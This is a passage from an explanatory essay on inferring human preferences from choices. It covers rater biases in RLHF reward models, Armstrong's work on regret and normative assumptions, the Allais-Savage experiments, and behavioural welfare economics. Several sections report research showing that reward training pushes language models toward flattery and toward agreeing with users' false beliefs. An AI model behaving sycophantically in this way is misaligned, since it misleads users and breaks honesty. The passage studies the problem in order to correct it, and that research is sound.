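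Hiring more raters with the same bias makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. Suppose two answers are equally good, so the correct value for the bonus is 0. If 65 of 100 raters choose the flattering answer, the 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from 0.21 to 1.03. If 6,500 of 10,000 do, it runs from 0.58 to 0.66.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction for raters under strain. The effects of strain average out as labels accumulate if it affects each rater independently and in no particular direction, but not if distressing work pushes many raters the same way. Such a shared shift in preferences is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes tests for it.

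### What reward models absorb

Real ratings include a rate close to the 65%. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train open reward models. When only one of the two answers used formatting such as lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers also differed in other ways, so raters may have chosen the formatted ones because they were better.

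Researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time (lists, length, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and leave the rest unchanged. Four reward models and a panel of people then compared the versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists. People chose the flattering version in only about half of the comparisons, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. Replacing human raters with language models could therefore make the bias toward flattery worse.

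Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a fondness for lists as a bias, but they measure a reward model's errors by its disagreement with people. By that measure, a reward model that favours lists as much as people do has correctly learned a preference.

The tendencies also vary with who is rating. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven sets of ratings. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, headings and lists raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on LMArena and Reddit but lowered them in a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who pools these datasets averages over people who want different things.

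Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters favour familiar wording. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness, and checked whether the more conventional answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. They measured how conventional a text was by the probability that a language model gave it before any training on human ratings, and wrote the reward as

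reward = true usefulness + α · log(probability of the text) + noise

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. The equation itself separates what people want from their errors, with correctness as a proxy for true usefulness and the liking for familiar wording treated as a bias. But familiar wording may also be easier to read, which a reader can reasonably want.

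Whatever its source, the liking makes a trained model repetitive. When several answers are equally good, training raises each one's original probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the power is 3, a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about coffee five times and got the same joke each time. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), such effects persist as the number of ratings grows.

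*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies answers to users who hold a false belief, a case where the facts are settled. It assumes unlimited comparisons, so no error comes from small samples. It proves that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters, the reward favours agreeing with the user exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. The sign of this average can differ from the majority preference. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

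Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had the models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a bias towards the user's suggestion in all five reward models it tested, though four newer ones did much better than an older one.

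Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, they want a true answer but choose a false one out of ignorance, much as Anna might take the bus because she thinks it is faster. Their choices could be the same in both cases, and the reward model would then learn the same scores.

### A different β for every comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula but let β change from one comparison to the next. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. Then

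β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so training in effect keeps the first choice and discards the last.

The estimate of β depends on the answer the rater chose. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who gets the problem wrong should receive a low β, and one who gets it right a high β. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on whether the question invited a bias, the trained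 model answered 9.4% of the smaller dataset's test questions correctly, compared with 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases:

- anchoring
- neglect of base rates
- the conjunction fallacy, as in Linda's case
- the gambler's fallacy
- insensitivity to sample size
- overconfidence
- the regression fallacy, which overlooks that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones
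- the sunk-cost fallacy

The larger one, CogBias, has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. The team left out stereotyping, which they considered a social bias and not a cognitive one.

Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a typical biased one. Instead of using human raters, they simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer. The judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for BRU and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for CogBias. The team trained a related Mistral model on the resulting rewards and counted its correct answers on new questions. Before this training, the model had scored 42.4% on CogBias.

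| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices for each correct one, varying β scored 49.2% on BRU and fixed β scored about 10%. The BRU test had only 21 questions, and the model's gain of 8.3 points over its untrained version was not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The Mistral model trained on CogBias lost no significant accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

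Horter and colleagues also tried fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. None of these values worked better than 1, because the more frequent choice gets the higher score at any positive β.

### Who decides that a choice is biased

The improvement must have come from the judge, not the simulated raters. When the raters made one biased choice for each correct one, you couldn't tell from their choices which answer was right, yet the trained model reached 82.7%. When they made three biased choices for each correct one, the trained model gained more than 80 points over fixed β on each of the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but at most 1 point on the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate.

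People also had to correct the judge. Its scores ran in the wrong direction on some CogBias biases, and the team used 20 annotated examples per bias to find and reverse these scores. The annotations supplied the correct direction, which behaviour alone cannot show. The team also chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones on questions with known answers.

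In the Linda problem, the correct answer follows from arithmetic, and hardly anyone would reject it after an explanation. Sunk costs are less clear. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket may be making a mistake, or may really hate waste. The dataset's answer key fixes one of these interpretations before training begins.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence for probability puzzles, but it is harder to apply to preferences for flattering or long responses, where there is no known correct answer to compare against.

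The method could also overcorrect there. In the example with two equally good answers, the judge might give D = 0.6 to every choice of the flattering one and D = 0.2 to every choice of the plain one. The 65% who chose flattery would then barely count, and the other 35% all chose the plain answer. The scores that best fit these weighted choices put the plain answer about 6 ahead, when the right difference is 0. This does no harm in Horter and colleagues' datasets, because one answer really is worse. When both answers are acceptable, the method would replace a mild bias towards flattery with a strong bias against it.

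Other researchers try to do without an outside judge. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a reliability for each comparison, on the assumption that most comparisons are reliable, and gives less weight to the minority that does not fit. In the flattery example, that minority is the 35% who chose the plain answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scores each rater against preferences it estimates from the raters' labels, so a rater who shares a common bias looks accurate. Both methods may catch careless raters, but neither can recognise a mistake that most raters make.

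Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose testing whether a preference is genuine by its consistency: a rater should give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Discarding such ratings seems sensible, but a rater who always rewards flattery would still pass the test, as would Clara if she went into the donut shop every day.

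Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results are evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise, but they do not show that the consistent raters are right, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will be very consistent.

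Sometimes researchers overrule raters who may have made no mistake. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Often the user had asked for something toxic and voted for the chatbot that supplied it. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such comparisons. This raised their reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, without measurably harming its other abilities. The reason for reversing the labels is that the answers are harmful, which would be true even if the users wanted exactly what they voted for.

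Written principles do not remove the need for such decisions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers, guided by the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That constitution explicitly discourages flattery, but the reward that researchers fitted to Gemma's choices still gave flattery a positive weight. In another version, they fixed the signs of the weights in advance so that behaviour they considered undesirable could never raise the reward.

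### Whether a fixed β is good enough

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. This is reasonable, because a flattery bonus of 0.62 changes the order of two answers only when they are close in quality. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when neither flatters, the correct answer leads by 2.94, and adding flattery to the wrong one reduces that lead only to 2.32. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured correction on most questions.

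An unknown β does not always matter. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a planner who allocates resources according to people's reported preferences. It finds that the mechanism still works when the planner has to estimate β, or how reliably each person chooses, provided that everyone's β is positive, which is itself a normative assumption.

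Ghafouri and colleagues argue that systematic inconsistencies may not average out at scale. They concede that nobody yet knows how much the problem affects finished models, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve them.

But small biases can grow during training. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds between two answers by e raised to the difference in their scores times the training strength. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the flattering one scores 0.62 higher. With a training strength of 5, the odds of flattery become 22 to 1, so a flattering answer that 65% of raters chose now appears about 96% of the time. Shapira and colleagues saw similar growth when they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made agreement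 more common on questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others.

Developers can look for such effects and correct them, but they may correct too much. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra examples in which the biased answer always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

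Bias toward longer answers is a similar case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made the reward model worse at predicting raters' choices. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Some of the apparent bias was probably a reasonable wish for fuller answers. To remove only the excess, a developer would have to know how much length the raters would want on reflection, which their choices do not show.

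## Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes

A developer could ask raters how long they would want an answer to be on reflection, and an observer could ask Clara about her donuts. People often volunteer this kind of information about some choices and not others, saying they should have gone to bed earlier or wish they had bought the other phone. If Clara regrets her donuts and Anna doesn't regret her bus rides, their remarks let an observer distinguish two habits that the noisy-rational model has to treat alike.

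When people say which of their choices were mistakes, that is behaviour too, so a machine can learn from it only under a further normative assumption, that regret reflects what people want. Armstrong has examined this assumption. "Regret" here has its everyday meaning, not the shortfall in reward it refers to in his theorems with Mindermann.

He doesn't think the assumption can be correct or incorrect, since no observation could confirm it. In his view it is part of the definition of what a person wants, and we should judge it by whether that definition seems good. One reader objected that this takes for granted that there is no independent truth about values. Someone who believes in such a truth could treat regret as evidence of it, but a machine would need the same assumption either way.

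### The sword and the iPhone

In Armstrong's example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They then say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Suppose they say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. The obvious reading is that they prefer the sword, but Armstrong begins by treating the sentences as mere sounds, which a person might like making for any reason. The reward function then has four parts:

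R = g·[gets the sword] + w·[says "happy"] + x·[says "happy" about the sword] + y·[says "happy" about the iPhone]

Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 if false. So g is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone. Once they have the sword, saying "happy" is worth w + x more to them than saying "unhappy", and once they have the iPhone, it is worth w + y more. Any of these numbers can be negative.

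Armstrong considers two planners, one that always picks the best option and one that always picks the worst. The rational planner produces these remarks if w + x is at least 0 and w + y is at most 0. The anti-rational planner produces them if both inequalities are reversed. Chance decides which gift arrives, so neither condition involves g. Four kinds of explanation therefore fit the remarks.

| Planner | Preferred gift | What the person is trying to do | If stated regret is accurate |
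|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | Tell the truth, and succeeds | Remains |
| Rational | iPhone | Lie, and succeeds | Ruled out |
| Anti-rational | Sword | Lie, and fails | Remains |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | Tell the truth, and fails | Ruled out |

Assuming that stated regret is accurate makes g positive, which rules out both explanations in which the person prefers the iPhone. It doesn't determine what the person wants to say, so the anti-rational sword lover is still possible. With g = 1, w = 0, x = −0.5 and y = 0.5, this person wants to hide their delight at the sword, but their planner always picks the worse of the two sentences, so they tell the truth whenever they try to lie. Their statement about the gift is therefore accurate, as the assumption requires.

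Armstrong then lets the person do something to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they are happy with it looks rational, and someone who avoids it and then says the same looks anti-rational. This doesn't rule out planners that are rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about talking, but they take longer to describe. If the person faces ten kinds of decision and can be rational or anti-rational about each, there are 1,024 possible combinations. "Rational every time" is a short description, while most of the others need a list of which decisions are rational.

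Favoring simple explanations helps somewhat here, because the regret assumption rules out the full reversal of planner and reward function that made this approach fail before. A person with reversed wants would prefer the iPhone, so their statements would be false. If the person's actions consistently match what they say they want, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational.

### Thanking an aunt for a sweater

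All this depends on stated regret always being accurate, which it isn't. People hide their disappointment from a relative who has just given them a present. They also complain for effect, or turn out to be talking about something else.

A researcher might weaken the assumption and say that people's statements about gifts are accurate 90% of the time, with random exceptions. Suppose Ben dislikes the sweaters his aunt gives him but thanks her warmly ten birthdays in a row. Each thank-you multiplies the odds that he likes them by 9, so ten multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. The inference fails because it treats Ben's politeness as random error when it is systematic. The noisy-rational model failed in the same way over Clara's lunches, where it treated temptation as random error.

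The researcher could add exceptions for relatives, job interviews, jokes and people who want sympathy. But Armstrong points out that adding "depending on the context" undoes the benefit of a simple rule, which excluded many strange explanations. With a long list of exceptions, someone can defend a strange explanation by assigning any remark that contradicts it to one of them. Writing the right list is also much the same task as separating biases from wants in the first place. Armstrong still thinks it is useful to assume that stated regret is often accurate, but getting the most out of that assumption would take a far better understanding of regret.

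Armstrong suggests that people could supply some of that understanding. A machine could ask Clara whether the regret she expressed to her doctor was genuine, and whether she would mean it if she said the same thing to a friend. If it assumes her answers are accurate, it can build a detailed account of when to believe her, without a researcher writing the exceptions by hand. He also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain or body. But to identify those signs, someone would first have to know which regrets were genuine.

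The second round of questions raises the same doubt as the first, because a person who misleads others about their motives can also mislead them about whether they were being honest. Armstrong concedes that a database of statements labelled as lies or truths is also human testimony. If other people do the labelling, the machine uses one group's biases to judge another's. He would rather have researchers teach the machine to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before applying it to their answers. He admits that this is also learning from what people say, but expects it to be more stable than letting the machine find its own categories.

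Even sincere regret may not show that a choice was a mistake. In the poker game, Alice calls with a full house because the odds favour her. If Bob turns out to hold the two tens, she will wish she hadn't called. Her regret is good evidence that she wanted the money but poor evidence that calling was a mistake, because with the same information she ought to call again. Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, as when someone says they knew it was wrong at the time. Only regret about the decision is direct evidence about the planner.

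Regret can also be too common to be informative. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a person who regrets whatever they choose, so that nobody could infer their preferences from their regrets. A machine that relied on regret alone might also try to reduce it, which it could do equally well by talking Clara out of feeling bad about donuts or by helping her get to the café. Armstrong therefore wants to combine this assumption with others.

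### Savage changes his mind

An observer can learn more from people's judgments of their own choices if they can first see exactly what is wrong with those choices. In a famous case from May 1952, the statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris to present his theory of rational choice. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais, a critic of such theories, asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2 below, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Each gamble pays according to which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

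| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage chose Gamble 1, a certain fortune, and then chose Gamble 4, a 10% chance of the larger prize, over Gamble 3, an 11% chance of the smaller one. Many people choose the same way. But these choices conflict with Savage's own sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they take. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical, so anyone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3.

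Allais had shown Savage the gambles as lists of prizes and probabilities. When Savage later arranged them by ticket, he came to prefer Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to Gamble 4.

If a person's reward depends only on the money they end up with, and u is the reward from each amount, Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 on average by

0.11·u($500,000) − 0.10·u($2,500,000) − 0.01·u($0)

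Gamble 3 beats Gamble 4 by the same amount. Whatever the values of u, the noisy-rational model therefore implies that one of Savage's lunchtime choices was a slip, unless both pairs are ties, but the choices don't show which one. Under the model, the probability that someone makes both choices is highest, at one in four, when the gambles in each pair are tied, so from these two choices alone the model would infer that Savage was indifferent in both cases. Savage's later verdict is more informative because it identifies the choice of Gamble 4 as the mistake.

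A different reward function makes both choices correct. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain $500,000 may feel much worse than drawing it in a gamble that was likely to pay nothing anyway. If that feeling counts as part of what the person wants, Gamble 2 becomes less attractive but Gamble 4 does not. Judging whether choices are consistent requires a view about which differences between them matter. Armstrong notes that nobody calls it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to choose differently. Savage thought tickets 12 to 100 gave no good reason to choose differently, while Allais thought the certainty of the $500,000 was one.

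Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, consider how Savage might have erred at lunch. He had all the relevant information, made no mistake in reasoning, and showed no lack of self-control. Later, he looked at the gambles differently. Allais's presentation had led him to compare a 90% chance of winning nothing with an 89% chance, whereas setting the gambles out by ticket led him to compare a 1% chance of winning nothing with no chance of it. He approved of the comparison by ticket, which suited his theory, but his reasoning did not show that anyone else had to approve of it.

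The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people did. In 1974 they gave 29 people a version of the problem without real money, and 59% made Allais's pair of choices. Those who did then read an argument for Savage's principle by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read an argument for Allais's choices by a fictional Dr A. When everyone chose again, most in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's. Dietrich and colleagues note that 29 people are too few to establish much.

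Slovic and Tversky also had a new group rate the two arguments before making any choices. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly followed Savage. An observer trying to tell whether these people would count Allais's choices as mistakes would seem to get a different answer from their ratings than from their choices.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 of them broke the sure-thing principle and 87 respected it. After reading the case for the principle, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to respect it. But 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it after they read the case for Allais, so the total number who broke it went from 60 to 61. An observer who looked only at the original 60 would conclude that about half the violations had been mistakes.

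The arguments still made a difference. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (Gambles 2 and 3 in Savage's version), for which nobody has a good argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. People seem to have treated the reverse pattern as an error and Allais's as a defensible option. That is a sensible way to use the arguments, but it does not settle whether Allais's choices are a mistake.

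### Choosing a principle first

In these tests an expert tells people what is wrong with their choices, and people may change their choices out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by having people choose the principles themselves. They define a mistake as a violation of a principle that the person would not maintain after fully understanding the principle and the choice. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University.

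In the first stage, participants looked at rules for choosing between lotteries, which the researchers drew as coloured circles. Under one rule, transitivity, anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine their choice or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect how much money they earned. The six standard rules were mixed with their opposites, such as choosing C over A in the same circumstances. About 85% of participants accepted each standard rule and about 10% accepted its opposite, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

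The second stage consisted of 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies because people tend to break the rules when making them. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. They were told only that the rule implied a different choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence rule, which is closely related to Savage's principle. Under the independence rule, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

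| Conflicts between rule and choice | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

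When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they sided with the rule about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence, which the original choices alone could not have provided, that those choices were often mistakes by the participants' own standards. They do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general. The result is strongest for simple rules. For example, some people chose one lottery from a set of three but rejected it after one of the others was removed. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 78% of these conflicts.

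The online results are weaker than they look. A quarter of online participants accepted the opposite of independence, a rule designed to be unappealing. Those who then broke this rule changed their choices to fit it as often as people did for independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to online participants paying less attention. It also suggests that some people adjust their choices to match any rule they have accepted, whether or not it reflects something they care about.

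More reflective people were not especially likely to keep the independence rule either. The online participants answered questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. The researchers call this only suggestive, but it weakens the claim that careful thought leads people to the standard theory.

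The conflicts that people left alone are hard to interpret. Some may be deliberate exceptions to a rule the person generally accepts. But hardly anyone could have a reason to break the rule against taking a lottery that gives a lower chance of exceeding any given prize. This was the most popular of the six rules, and 90% of participants accepted it, yet participants left 49% of conflicts with it in place. Some probably did not see the problem, and others may have been tired. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33% of their first conflicts with a rule unresolved and 65% of their last.

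Nielsen and Rehbeck also did not let people revise choices that already fitted a rule, because they wanted to avoid tiring them further. The Osnabrück results suggest that this omission matters, because there the changes in one direction cancelled out those in the other. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether violations are mistakes or intended, and notes that both ways of running them involve some education or "preaching". People therefore judge their choices just after a lesson, and the content of the lesson can affect their judgments.

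### The rational agent inside

Economists have traditionally measured how well off people are by whether they get what they choose, and that measure fails if many choices are mistakes. Behavioural welfare economics tries to repair it by working out what people would choose without their errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the approach in *Nudge*, have in mind a person with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Thaler has said they want to reduce only "what people would themselves call errors". The preferences that remain after this correction are called latent preferences, and they correspond to the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme.

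Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They count one option as better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, an economist may set some of them aside, but only on evidence from outside the choices, such as signs that the person did not notice or could not process the relevant information. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left before stepping into the road and doesn't see the traffic coming from the right, so stepping out isn't evidence that the visitor wanted to be run over.

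This works well for Anna if she takes the bus because she thinks it is faster. An economist can ask her how long each journey takes, find that she is wrong by ten minutes, and disregard the choice. It helps less with Clara. Measurements might show that the smell of donuts makes her hungrier at the shop door, but being hungry is a good reason to eat. The evidence shows what state she was in, but we need a further normative assumption to decide whether choices made in that state should count.

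Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that economists can often identify mistakes from choices if they add modest assumptions about what people care about. For example, suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and someone would rather have $9 if the next toss is tails than $10 if it is heads. If they care only about the money, they must wrongly think tails is more likely than heads, so economists can infer both what they want and their error from the choice. But if they enjoy betting on tails, they have made no error. The inference depends on assuming that people don't care which way a coin lands, which is very safe to assume but isn't supported by the bet itself.

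Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that the project relies on an inner rational agent, and that its advocates have not explained how such an agent would reason. Suppose Ben takes whichever of two desserts is at the front of the counter. He sees both, knows what is in them and isn't struggling to resist either. His attention, information, reasoning and self-control are not at fault, so correcting them would not change his choice. He may have no settled preference for the economist to recover.

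Dietrich and colleagues, who include Sugden, add that finding an inconsistency in someone's choices does not show which choice was the mistake. Someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x has to give up at least one of these choices to become consistent, but it could be any of the three. The same problem arises in Savage's own example of an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Savage took the temptation to be the error, but the man could equally conclude that he is too stingy about small purchases. Economists have used that idea to explain why people turn down small gambles that are in their favour.

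Defenders of the approach have several replies, including two that need no inner agent. Beck appeals to structural rationality, but this doesn't determine which of two conflicting attitudes to correct, as with Clara's plan and her donuts. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks neither dessert above the other if Ben's choices conflict and no outside evidence counts against any of them. This seems the right answer about Ben, but it gives no guidance to a machine that has to bring him something.

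Sunstein recommends testing empirically whether people want the kind of help he and Thaler have in mind. That would settle cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as the visitor who looks the wrong way. In the Allais case, the Osnabrück experiment suggests that an adviser could persuade people to adopt either pattern of choices and then report that many of them had endorsed it.

Dietrich and colleagues also consider guiding each person through Savage's reasoning in a structured interview. Each person would then be judged by their own standard of error, so economists would not need one that everybody accepts. But the interview would produce a consistent answer only if some way of presenting the choice leads to consistent preferences and the person approves of that presentation. Savage did approve, but someone else might see the conflict just as clearly and keep Gamble 4, or switch to Gamble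 3 and then switch back on seeing the original list of probabilities.

### What people miss about themselves

A machine that acts on people's verdicts gives them a reason to adjust what they say. If Clara knows that admitting regret will make it steer her away from the donut shop, she may deny having any. She may also exaggerate her regret if she wants help keeping to her plan. To allow for this, the machine would need information about what she wants from the conversation. The same problem arises with the person with the sword, who might be trying to lie.

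Sincere answers shift too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cites survey research by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions. Schuman and Ludwig linked the effect to a sense of fairness: people who have just allowed something to one side feel they should allow it to the other. The second answer might be more carefully considered, or the person might only want to look consistent, and the answers do not show which.

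Clara's answers could show the same effect. She may call the donuts a mistake after a question about her health, but not after one about the best part of her day. Suppose she regrets them 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. A researcher would get an average of 50% only by asking the two questions equally often. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a reason not to rely on people's assessments of their own rationality. A reward function inferred from those assessments would partly reflect how somebody presented the issue, what had happened to the person beforehand, and the culture they live in.

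Some mistakes never come up in the answers because people could not have found them without help. Clara knows about the donuts, but the keyboard buyer who offered $38.75 after thinking of the number 80 has no idea that the number raised the offer. The buyer will probably say that the keyboard seemed worth the money. A method that relies on regret corrects only the errors people notice, so it would treat $38.75 as a real valuation, just as the noisy-rational model does.

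People also tend to think they have fewer biases than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues measured it by comparing how prone people think they are to various biases with how prone they think others are. So telling the buyer about anchoring may not be enough, because the buyer can accept that it affects most people and still stand by the $38.75. An observer who knows about the number would find it easier to call the price a mistake.

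## Clickbait and the assumptions people share about one another

People judge one another's choices all the time without asking, and programmers do it when they build systems for other people. Armstrong's example is a company such as Facebook that wants to show its users less clickbait. Clickbait is roughly whatever people are likely to click on but would not, in the end, want to see, so its definition refers to people's preferences as well as their behaviour.

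Suppose readers click on "You won't believe what this actor looks like now" 20% of the time and on "Council changes bus timetable" 5% of the time. If ignoring a headline is worth the same to them in both cases, the first headline's value is 1.56 higher under the noisy-rational model with β = 1. More click data would make that figure more precise but would not show whether readers were glad they had clicked. Time spent on the page doesn't show this either, because someone who leaves after five seconds may be disappointed or may have wanted only to see the photograph.

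The programmers could still build a filter. In Armstrong's account, they pick some clear examples of clickbait, look at how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts that attract the same kind of engagement. They label the candidates by hand, retrain the network and repeat this several times, checking its decisions now and then. They may also inspect the network for features that shouldn't matter. Some networks trained to recognise dumbbells learned to detect human arms, and programmers can try to remove such faults.

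Armstrong thinks this could work but would differ from training a network to recognise dogs. Whether a photograph contains a dog is fairly objective, and the programmers' choices approximate the answer. For clickbait, they have to supply the answer themselves each time they choose an example, label a candidate or decide that the network has had enough training. Suppose the network flags every story about actors. When the programmers choose whether to treat this as a bug, they are deciding whether readers really want some celebrity news.

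Armstrong does not object to this. He and Mindermann had already inferred that people share normative assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes, and he attributes the similarity to evolution. He concludes that programmers may, to a large extent, validly use their own assumptions, and that there may be no other way for now. He asks only that they realise they are doing it. One of his readers compared the practice to a jury trial, where courts ask people directly because written law only approximates what people think.

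But Armstrong judges how similar people are by comparing them with a random agent that interprets other random agents by random assumptions. By that standard people are almost identical, and they would all reject the idea that readers want the opposite of what they click on. The filter, though, has to decide about celebrity news, where a programmer who despises gossip may well disagree with a reader who enjoys it. Courts also try to draw jurors from the public, whereas a company hires its programmers for other reasons.

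### Why "Thor is angry" sounds simple

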